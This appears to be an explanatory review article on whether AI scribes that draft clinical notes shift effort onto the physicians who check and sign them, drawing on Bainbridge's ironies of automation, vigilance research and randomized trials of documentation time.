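# Do AI-drafted clinical notes shift effort onto the physician who signs them? Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the evidence from AI scribes

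## How an AI-drafted note is made, checked and signed

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, is software that records a clinical visit and drafts the note from the conversation. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the signed note enters the patient's medical record. Health systems have bought the software mainly to relieve clinicians of typing, which many do during visits and again in the evening, but clinicians still have to check the draft. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating the routine part of a job can leave people with harder supervisory work and with skills that fade from lack of use. Whether that holds for physicians who sign AI drafts depends a good deal on what the software can capture and what the signer has to add.

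### The parts of a note and its uses

Most visit notes follow the same order. The history covers the patient's account of the complaint, how it began, earlier illnesses and current medicines. The examination covers what the clinician saw, felt, heard and measured, and test results often come next. The assessment is the clinician's judgment of what is wrong, and the plan lists prescriptions, tests, referrals and follow-up. A microphone can pick up most of the history because patients say it aloud, but much of the examination happens in silence, and the clinician may never say some of the assessment aloud.

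The next clinician to see the patient, often the same one months later, reads the note to pick up the case, and specialists work from it after a referral. Payment also depends on the note. UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation*, a compliance guide from a Texas medical school, tells auditors to check that the note supports the service the clinician billed. In England, general practices need particular terms in their notes to earn payments under a national quality scheme. Practice staff raised this as a worry in Cresswell, Rose and colleagues' *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026). In a lawsuit, the note serves as evidence of what happened. Patients also read their notes, and in the United States federal rules in force since April 2021 give them electronic access.

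The same draft may not suit all of these readers. Cresswell and colleagues interviewed 45 people around a pilot in the English Midlands in 2025 and found that general practitioners (GPs) mostly valued brevity, while hospital clinicians wanted more detail.

### From conversation to draft

Suppose a woman sees her family doctor about a painful shoulder. Before turning on the AI scribe, the doctor asks whether she agrees to be recorded. At the Permanente Medical Group, the Kaiser Permanente physicians' group in Northern California, patients could read a one-page handout and posters, and physicians obtained consent before using the scribe, according to the American Medical Association (AMA) article *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK GPs, found that 63% of the 141 who used an AI scribe routinely sought consent;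 they reported that a tenth of patients or fewer declined. If the woman declines, the doctor writes the note without the scribe.

A patient who agrees to be recorded may still hold something back. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a review of 27 papers on AI scribes by Lucas Seuren and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh. The reviewers were concerned that patients may avoid mentioning drug use, domestic violence or mental illness while being recorded. Their account of the risks rests largely on editorials, so it is more a reason to look for the effect than a measurement of it.

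The doctor then starts the recording on a phone or a desktop computer, which captures only sound. The woman points to the top of her shoulder and says that it hurts here. The doctor lifts her arm, sees her wince, presses on the joint and says nothing. The software receives only her words and some seconds of quiet. Clinicians have learned to say aloud what the recording would otherwise miss. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics that physicians have to narrate the examination, which he called "a little weird" for anyone new to it. A GP in the English pilot described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room". Some of the clinicians whom Cresswell and colleagues interviewed thought that reasoning aloud improved the consultation, while others found that it disturbed the way they talked to patients.

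Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. The usual measure of its quality, word error rate, is the number of words added, dropped or replaced, divided by the number of words spoken. A lost "not" therefore counts the same as a lost "the", even though losing the "not" would reverse the meaning if the woman with the sore shoulder said she did not fall on it. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, cite clinicians' reports of this confusion between "did" and "did not". *Beyond WER* (2026) describes a test for such errors that adds background noise to a dialogue and compares the language model's clinical reasoning with and without it, so that any systematic difference comes from the sound. Seuren's review notes that speech-to-text systems also often drop or garble "um" and "hmm", which can signal that a patient is unsure.

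The software also has to work out who said each line of the transcript, a step called diarization. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) notes that a symptom the patient reported becomes an examination finding when the software attributes it to the clinician. If the woman says that her shoulder is swollen and the software assigns the line to the doctor, the draft may list a swelling that the doctor never saw.

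Some systems keep no audio after this point. *Ambient AI Scribes Reduce Clinician Burden, TPMG Pilot Reveals* (Pennic, 2024) reports that the scribe used at the Permanente Medical Group converted speech to text without retaining the recording. This protects the patient's privacy, but a doctor who doubts a line in the draft cannot replay what was said.

Next, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text on request, writes the draft note from the transcript. In Stanford's emergency department, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the draft arrived within minutes of the end of the recording, divided into history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. The model has to select what to include, condense it and translate everyday speech into medical terms, and it can make mistakes at each step. For example,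 if the woman says early on that she takes ibuprofen every day, then corrects herself near the end to say she stopped in the spring, a draft based on the first remark lists a drug she no longer takes. The doctor might also ask about breathlessness because the pain could come from the heart, then rule that out without saying so. The transcript would include the question and answer but not the doctor's reasoning. Clinicians in the English pilot said that the scribe struggled with this kind of unspoken reasoning. A draft may also contain a hallucination, something that was neither said nor done in the visit.

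*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) compared AI drafts of 3,000 primary-care visits at US hospitals with reference notes taken from the patients' records, and sorted the facts missing from the drafts by cause. Nearly half of the gap came from visual or physical findings, context that the speakers took for granted, lay phrasing and speech-recognition errors. A short question to the clinician could have filled those gaps. The proportion is approximate because a language model assigned the categories, which clinical experts then curated. Still, the clinician has a practical reason to review the draft, since the person who was in the room often knows what the recording lacks.

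### Review and signature

Review is everything the clinician does between receiving the draft and signing it. The draft appears inside the electronic health record if the scribe is integrated; otherwise the clinician copies it across by hand and, in some clinics, before that pastes the patient's medical history, medicines and test results into the scribe. Clinicians in the English pilot spent much of their review cutting unnecessary detail and rearranging summaries. They also added missing information, including medication doses, parts of the patient's history, and items that nobody says aloud in a consultation, such as prescription numbers and reimbursement codes. Medical secretaries did some of this work.

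A clinician can correct a misspelling from the draft alone, but finding an omission requires a second source. When the audio is no longer available, that source is mostly the clinician's memory, helped by the existing record. The text's appearance gives little warning of errors. *Beyond WER* notes that AI scribes, in contrast to human ones, can make errors that are "deceptively well-formatted", so a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

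Finally, the clinician signs the note, attesting that it is "accurate and complete", in UTHealth Houston's words, and taking responsibility for it. Stanford's emergency department added a section to the note in which the physician documents having told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text. Neither a signature nor such a statement proves that anyone read the draft. Medical Economics found that UCSF has no technical mechanism to confirm that a physician has opened and read a note before signing it.

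### Signing text that someone else typed

Physicians signed notes they had not typed long before language models existed. In teaching hospitals, a trainee commonly writes the note and a senior physician reads it, adds a statement and signs. The senior physician can ask the trainee what a sentence means, and over some months learns whose notes need a closer look. Human scribes also write notes for physicians, typing during the visit either in the room or remotely. A scribe in the room can see the patient point at her shoulder. Hospitals have used scribes with some success against burnout, writes Cheng (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*. Leung, Coristine and Benis, in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, repeat an earlier author's complaint that nobody systematically collects data on clinical errors due to medical scribes, so it is unknown how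 often scribes' notes led to harm and there is no firm human baseline for judging the software.

There is better evidence on dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health systems dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording, replaying it at different speeds, and compared all three versions with that transcript. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or litigation.

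| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error (of 217) | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 7.4 | 209 | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 92 | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by about nine tenths, and the physicians then roughly halved what was left. The physicians also added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37. But 16 signed notes still contained blanks that transcriptionists had left for the physician to fill in where a word was unintelligible, and in three of these notes the missing word was clinically significant. In one case the software dropped the words "as needed" from an oxycodone prescription, and neither the transcriptionist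 nor the physician corrected the omission. Half of the notes were still unsigned after 23 hours, by which time the physician may have remembered the dictation poorly.

The error rates do not carry over to AI scribes, because speech recognition from 2016 is out of date and all the notes went through one vendor's service. The division of labor is more informative. A dictating physician composed every sentence, and a professional editor worked on the text before the physician signed it. Someone who signs an AI draft usually checks wording generated by a model, without an editor in between. A few services do add a person. *Large Language Models in Surgery* describes a hybrid in which remote human scribes supplement the AI.

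According to Leung and colleagues, the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera and colleagues expected documentation to move through three stages. In the first, people write notes with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, people and software work together to turn conversations into summaries. In the third, software documents visits by itself, with human input only in exceptional cases. In 2025, Leung and colleagues placed health care in the second stage, where a clinician still has to approve every note.

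### How many clinicians use AI scribes

Kaiser Permanente was among the first to use the software on a large scale. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 of its physicians used an AI scribe in about 2.5 million patient encounters, according to Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical visit note taking*. Fewer than half of them, nearly 3,500, used it in at least 100 encounters. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* gives a later count of more than 4 million encounters. At UCSF, roughly 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, Medical Economics reported in September 2026.

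Some studies count clinicians as adopters if they have tried a scribe once, but the share of visits that a scribe drafts is a better indication of how much checking clinicians do. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the Cleveland Clinic. More than a year after the rollout in March 2025, over 4,800 clinicians had used the software, across more than 3.5 million encounters. Those who had used it at least 50 times used it in 70% of eligible encounters. Several of the paper's authors work for the vendor. In Spain, *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* recorded a rise in scribe use from 2.7% to about 31% of all outpatient consultations between September 2024 and December 2025.

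The British figures conflict. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and published the results in May 2026. They found that 40% were using an AI scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations, and another 23% had used one and stopped. *Ambient AI in primary care* had found only 14% using one a month or so earlier, and a few weeks of growth can hardly explain the difference. The two surveys recruited through different online services for doctors. Derksen's sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce, though weighting it for sex and job role raised the share slightly, to 43%. Use among British GPs was probably substantial by late 2025, but the two results are too far apart to show how common it was.

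Across the United States, use is well below that of the large early adopters. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The question also covers tools other than scribes. Access is getting easier because Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, now builds a scribe into its software. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) reports this from an Amsterdam hospital that adopted the scribe early.

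## Bainbridge's argument and what it predicts for note signing

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the outputs of many kinds of medical AI as a safeguard, according to *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ* by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026). Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this is too much to ask of busy clinicians, who would have to reliably catch a complex system's errors while also looking after patients. The arrangement came from engineering, where people had raised a similar objection four decades earlier.

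Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about operators who supervise automatic equipment in process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one would expect. The irony here is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person who supervises it.

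### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Bainbridge calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They need not fit together or suit a human being, and designers may give little thought to supporting the person who does them. They mostly consist of watching the equipment and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

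Taking over from automatic equipment depends on skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching automatic equipment may have become a novice again. People usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

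Knowledge also fades without use, like a school subject never thought about again after the exam. People gain useful knowledge of a process mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching cannot fully replace practice. Bainbridge worried in particular about the next generation. The people who supervised automated plants in her day still drew on their experience of running them by hand, which their successors would lack.

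An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage". It consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out from the readings, for example that a tank will be full in ten minutes and that a certain valve will then need opening. Building it takes time, so operators who were about to control a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly lacks this knowledge and must act on very little information.

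Bainbridge thought that people could not keep watch effectively for long. She relied on the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who began studying attention during the Second World War because British airborne radar observers were missing submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts that the observers were trained and motivated but missed more the longer they watched. When Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar display for two hours, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", which goes well beyond the decline Mackworth measured. She proposed leaving the job to alarms, but then asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

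Even an operator who stays alert faces a further difficulty, and Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than a person, yet asks a person to check it. The computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgment was too poor for the original job, it is hard to see why the operator should trust it over the computer's.

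Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automation may need the greatest spending on training. Operators who supervise a very reliable system get almost none of the practice that frequent alarms would give them.

### The log, the computer aid and the hidden fault

Three shorter passages in the article describe situations similar to that of a physician signing a draft note. In one, Bainbridge notes that plants often made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She cites no study for this, but it seems plausible. Likewise, a physician can sign a note without taking in what it says, so a signature is weak evidence of attention.

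Bainbridge also cites a study that A. R. Ephrath presented in 1980, in which a system performed worse when its operators had a computer aid. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. This is the nearest thing in the article to a direct test of whether review can take more effort than it saves, but the evidence is thin. Bainbridge gives the study one sentence, without figures, and her reference is to a talk at a NATO symposium. Elsewhere she cites an experiment by Ephrath and Laurence Young in which people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She inferred that automatic help is most useful when the workload is high.

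Bainbridge also insisted that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She considered gradual decline under strain a drawback in a machine because it gives the supervisor no clear moment to step in, although engineers often counted it as a strength in people. AI drafts have a similar problem. If the software leaves out a patient's allergy, the note still looks complete. Even obvious failures can still go uncorrected. In the 2016 study of dictated notes, physicians signed 16 notes that still had visible blanks.

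### How the argument has held up

*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) reports that some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's article by late 2016. Strauch, who had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, found several that closely matched Bainbridge's description. On one cruise ship, the captain and a senior officer entered unsuitable settings into the automatic steering and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, saw the ship turning too sharply and took manual control. His corrections made it swing further each time until it heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. In three airliner accidents between 1984 and 2013, pilots failed to monitor their airspeed because they thought the automatic throttle was controlling it.

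Strauch also described how automation can mislead employers about an operator's skill. A captain who had failed two flight examinations before qualifying routinely let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches, which hid how weak he was at them. In 1994 he crashed in conditions where he had to manage the airspeed himself. An AI scribe that writes good notes for everyone could likewise make it harder to see which physicians or trainees cannot write one.

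But accidents selected afterward cannot show how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates the flights on which it worked. Strauch himself points out that flying, refining and nuclear power had all become safer. Around 1983 the United States often had two or three major airline accidents a year; when he wrote, the most recent fatal one had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Automation can evidently make supervision harder and still leave people safer overall, and the same could be true of medical notes.

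Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended Bainbridge's argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She held that Bainbridge's problems all remained and added five of her own. The one about AI's limited intelligence describes the chatbots of early 2023 and is out of date. The others concern how hard it is for people to understand and judge AI, and several become more serious as the software improves. For example, people normally decide how far to trust information by considering where it came from, how old it is and whether anything contradicts it. Fluent, confident prose removes these cues. Endsley also describes anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and then look for reasons to agree or disagree. A physician who reads a draft this way checks it for errors but may never consider what a note written from scratch would have included.

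Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of how well they understood a situation had very little to do with how well they actually understood it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported being more complacent. She suggests both can be true, with awareness better at some moments and worse at others. Clinicians' assurances that they read every draft carefully are therefore weak evidence that they catch the errors.

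*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) is the extension of Bainbridge's argument closest to note writing. It reviews studies of people working with software that produces text, code or images, and describes how their role shifts from producing the work to evaluating it. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Checking the generated code was the bottleneck. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about programming today, but the participants' explanation, that they found it hard to spot mistakes in code they had not written, is still relevant.

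An advertising study in the same review is closer to clinical notes. Expert and novice copywriters were overconfident about AI drafts and did not revise them thoroughly. They also produced worse work when the AI wrote most of the text than when it only commented on theirs. In their only sentence on medicine, Simkute and colleagues write that AI-generated records "may" detach physicians from their patients' history, so that physicians then spend extra time working out what is missing.

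### Five predictions for the signer

Bainbridge's argument leads to five predictions about people who sign AI drafts, though she wrote nothing about medical notes: their effort would shift to checking, their attention would lapse, their skills would fade, they would lose an up-to-date understanding of the case, and they would need added support to check reliably.

A physician who writes a note unaided decides what it should say and types it. A scribe does most of the typing, but the physician still decides what the note should say and now also has to read and correct the draft. The scribe saves time only if reading and correcting take less time than the typing did. If typing a note takes five minutes, a draft that needs three minutes of reading and correction saves two minutes, while one that needs six adds a minute. Ephrath's operators were worse off because they continued to make decisions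 themselves, duplicating the work of their aid. A scribe mainly replaces typing, which physicians can stop doing, so it has more potential to save time. Even then, the remaining work could feel harder. Bainbridge thought that removing the easy parts of a job could make the difficult parts more difficult, and a few minutes of close checking may tire a physician more than the same minutes of routine typing.

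Attention should lapse more as drafts get better. In vigilance experiments, people detect a signal less reliably when it appears less often. A physician who signs 20 drafts a day would come across about one serious error a day if one draft in 20 contained one, but only about one every two working weeks if one in 200 did. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in an issue brief that clinicians may become less vigilant with AI that rarely errs and then miss the few errors it makes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practiced with frequent signals later did better than others, whether or not the signals had become rare. If this carries over to notes, physicians who learned on an error-prone early scribe may check drafts better than those whose first scribe made few errors.

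The effect of time pressure is less clear. Both AHRQ and Simkute and colleagues expect people to rely on automation more when they are overloaded. Bainbridge, however, quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators overrode the computer much more often under heavy loads than under light ones, when they let it do most of the work. A physician with a full waiting room would have to rewrite the draft to override it but can accept it with one click, so greater reliance seems more likely.

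The predictions about effort and attention also imply opposite effects on physicians' time, since checking every line takes time that signing without reading saves. A large time saving could therefore mean that drafts are good and quick to check, or that physicians have stopped checking them. Logged time cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a low edit rate, because a perfect draft and an unread one both go into the record unchanged. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which errors were in the draft and which remained in the signed note.

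The way to test a scribe's effect on skills is to take the scribe away. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) lists three results that would show harm: trainees write worse notes on standard cases than earlier trainees did, their diagnostic reasoning declines when the AI is withdrawn, and those who used AI most score lower on reasoning tests at the end of training. Equal or better performance on the same tests would suggest that the software helps people learn. Ekstrom found no longitudinal study of trainees with different amounts of AI exposure.

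Writing a note makes a physician work out how the facts fit together, so a physician who only reviews a draft may lose the current picture of the patient. Bainbridge cites the psychologist Fergus Craik's review of memory research, which found that people remember material better the more they have processed its meaning. She wonders how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they did not have to think about it. A physician might likewise think less about a well-organized draft, and then know the patient less well at the next visit or when a colleague calls.

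If these difficulties are real, telling physicians to read carefully will not be enough. They will need something that draws attention to likely errors or makes them easy to verify. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) made a similar argument about clinical AI generally in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. Their paper is a commentary, so it adds informed opinion to Bainbridge's reasoning but does not test it.

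| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to checking | Review takes back most of the time saved on typing, or clinicians feel as loaded as before | Documentation time and total record time both fall, felt workload falls, and errors do not rise |
| Attention lapses | Clinicians sign drafts with known errors in them, and miss more as errors become rarer | Clinicians catch nearly all serious errors, even after months with a reliable scribe |
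| Skills fade | Regular users write or reason worse without the scribe than they used to | Performance without the scribe holds steady, and new trainees match earlier ones |
| The reviewer loses the current picture | Clinicians remember less about patients whose notes they reviewed than about those whose notes they wrote | Memory is as good or better, perhaps because clinicians listen more during the visit |
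| Reliable checking needs added support | Clinicians catch clearly more errors with tools that help them check than with instructions alone | Careful reading without such tools catches as many |

### How a clinic differs from a control room

A physician knows far more about the visit than a plant operator knows about a process that has been running by itself. Having asked the questions, examined the patient and made the decisions, the physician usually has the picture that an operator would need half an hour to build. An experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, which Strauch cites, found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. Physicians still conduct the visit themselves and automate only the record. This greatly weakens the prediction about the lost picture for a note signed straight after the visit. It weakens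 the prediction less for notes left until the next day, or for what the physician remembers at a follow-up visit three months later.

Because the physician was at the visit, the check is also less hopeless than the one Bainbridge described. Health systems buy scribes to save clinicians work, not because the software is more reliable than the physician about what the examination showed. But the draft may be more accurate than the physician's memory about what people said, since the software worked from the whole recording. If the draft dates the patient's cough to March and the physician remembers May, nothing in the draft shows which is right, and the physician may no longer have a recording to consult.

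The half-hour limit on attention hardly applies to a note that takes two minutes to read. Clinicians also see patients between notes, and interruptions help maintain attention. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. A physician who reviews 15 drafts in one evening sitting is closer to Mackworth's observers, but each draft is still a new text with a clear end, and somebody expects a decision about it.

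However, Bainbridge also expected poor monitoring for a separate reason, that operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. This does not depend on fatigue, and regular breaks would not cure it. AHRQ calls the effect of reliable AI a "vigilance decrement", but in Mackworth's research that term refers to a decline within a single session, so his experiments support it only indirectly. Vigilance research is more useful for showing that people can miss signals in different ways. They may fail to tell a signal from its background, half-notice it and decide not to report it, or not be looking. A physician may likewise misread a dose, see an odd phrase and let it pass, or sign without opening the note. *The vigilance decrement* cites some early investigators who attributed most missed signals to a growing reluctance to report when events come slowly. If this is also true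 of notes, physicians may be letting through some errors that they could have recognized.

Signing a note is also less urgent than the work of Bainbridge's operator, who may have only minutes or seconds to stabilize a plant. Bainbridge ended her article by acknowledging that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not short of time. If the scribe breaks down, the physician can type the note, though perhaps slowly. Physicians also continue to question, examine and diagnose patients every day, so most of their clinical skills stay in use. The prediction about fading skills therefore applies only to the work the scribe takes over, which is selecting the facts and putting them into a coherent account. It remains strongest for trainees, who may never have learned to do this without help. Physicians are still under time pressure from the next patient and the end of the working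 day, and this is likely to affect how thoroughly they read the notes.

The physician can also throw the draft away. Bainbridge saw a straightforward answer for any process that can be shut down simply and cheaply, and a draft is easy to delete. In the example above, a physician who spends one minute on a bad draft before giving up on it loses that minute and then writes the note as usual. This limits the extra work, provided that the physician recognizes a bad draft early. Medical Economics reported that some physicians at UCSF stopped using the scribe altogether after they caught errors and decided that they could not trust it. A study of regular users therefore leaves out many of the physicians for whom checking was the greatest burden, and perhaps some of the most careful checkers.

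Physicians who sign notes get less feedback on their mistakes than process operators do. Bainbridge noted that people who control a process by hand often see the result within seconds and can correct their own mistakes. A physician who signs a note with a wrong dose may hear of it weeks later from a pharmacist, or never. Mackworth found that feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline in detection, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling physicians to review every draft carefully is much closer to urging attention than to giving feedback, and without feedback, a physician who misses errors has little reason to suspect it.

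## Time and felt workload: what is saved and what comes back

The net time saved by an AI draft is the time the physician would have spent composing the note minus the time spent checking the draft. Composing includes deciding what to say as well as typing it, and checking means comparing the draft with memory or the existing record.

*Net saving = composing time − (reading time + verifying time + correcting time)*

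Verifying is the easiest part to skip, and a time log shows a skipped check and an efficient one alike, as time saved.

### How much checking a draft can bear

Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared AI-drafted notes for 248 emergency visits at a Melbourne hospital with the notes doctors finally entered. They estimated time from word counts and the general population's average typing and reading speeds, without timing anyone, so the example is artificial but easy to follow.

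| Task, for all 248 notes | Words | Words per minute | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the final notes from scratch | 54,140 | 52 | 17.4 |
| Reading the drafts once | 44,589 | 238 | 3.1 |
| Typing the words that doctors added | 18,140 | 52 | 5.8 |

Subtracting the added typing from the 17.4 hours leaves about 11.5 hours, and the draft saves time only if checking takes less than that. Plain reading takes 3.1 hours, so checking can take up to roughly 3.7 times as long as plain reading. For the average note, that allows 45 seconds to read the draft and about two more minutes to verify it. That is enough time to look up a dose or a date in the record, but probably not every one.

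How long a doctor can spend checking a draft before losing time depends on the doctor's typing speed and the quality of the draft. A fast typist, at 65 words a minute, has less time to save and breaks even when checking takes about three times as long as plain reading. Even with a perfect draft, the limit is about 4.6 times, the ratio of reading speed to typing speed. Akhlaghi and colleagues also counted ten seconds per note for the software to produce the draft, plus some time for deletions, and calculated a total saving of 7.1 hours. They assumed that doctors read each draft once at normal speed and verify nothing, so any time spent on verification would reduce that saving.

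The paper's word counts do not fully add up. Adding the inserted words to the drafts and subtracting the 2,274 deleted words gives 60,455 words, about 6,300 more than the paper reports for the final notes. If the counts for the drafts and the edits are right, the break-even point rises to about 4.3.

A larger problem is that typing time differs from composing time. Pausing to think makes composing slower than typing, but templates and text that the record fills in automatically make it much faster. In Stanford's emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* gives a median note of 8,874 characters for visits without the scribe, and a median of 215 seconds of documentation during the shift. Typing that many characters at 52 words a minute would take nearly half an hour. Most of the text must have been entered without typing, so a model that assumes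 doctors type every word can greatly overstate the time a scribe saves.

### What randomized trials found

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), time spent in each note fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX it fell by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

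UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that with Nabla, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the software's effect look nearly twice as large as it was, and many studies of AI scribes have no control group.

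Physicians in the trial used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%, but the averages cover all visits. If the whole 23-second difference came from the visits in which physicians used Nabla, they saved about 80 seconds per visit there. The trial does not show why physicians left the scribe off in the other visits. Perhaps they expected it to help less there, in which case using it in every visit would not have tripled the saving.

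An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compares the two products directly and puts Nabla 7.8% ahead, with an interval that only just excludes zero. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteer clinicians at Duke University try two scribes in random order, and one saved about three minutes a day more than the other. The choice of software evidently matters, but vendors update their products often, so both results apply more to the versions tested than to the companies.

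The University of Wisconsin trial gave a larger estimate. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge design, in which 66 practitioners received the Abridge scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the team chose this design because it could not practically give everyone the scribe at once. Only practitioners willing to use the scribe could enter the trial, and once they had it, the typical practitioner used it for about 71% of notes.

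Time on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 10 to 33), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, and this estimate hardly changed when the researchers removed the most extreme observations. Work outside working hours fell by 30 minutes a day in the full data, but by only about 11 minutes, no longer a significant change, when they left out the top 3% of observations. UW Health advertises 30 minutes a day less documentation in its own announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. That is more than the trial's estimate for notes and happens to equal its after-hours estimate from the full data.

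The Wisconsin practitioners had agreed in advance to use the scribe and used it more than twice as often as those at UCLA, which probably explains part of the gap between the two sites. The gain in Wisconsin was also in addition to any gain from templates, which 56 of the 66 practitioners there already used to write notes.

A smaller trial adds little. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) randomly assigned 25 volunteers in community primary care to DAX and 20 to their usual methods. The seven heaviest users spent 1.4 minutes less on notes per single-problem visit, but with so few people the difference could well be due to chance (P = 0.38). The researchers also defined the heavy-user group after the trial, which loses much of the benefit of randomizing.

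### Less typing during the visit, more work after it

Logged minutes do not show when in a visit the work happens. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto as they saw people playing patients, twice with a scribe and twice without. Documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without the scribe and 11.2% with it. They describe this drop in share as a 69.1% reduction in documentation time, which sounds far better than the results of any of the trials.

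However, Murray and colleagues defined documentation as typing, handwriting and pasting, so reading a draft did not count. Physicians typed for 194 seconds during the visit without the scribe and not at all with it. But with the scribe, the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds (P = 0.06), and scrolling rose from 10 to 40 seconds. The total encounter took about as long either way. Waiting for the draft took 29 seconds on average, which may explain about half of the added time after the visit. Reading and editing probably explain the rest.

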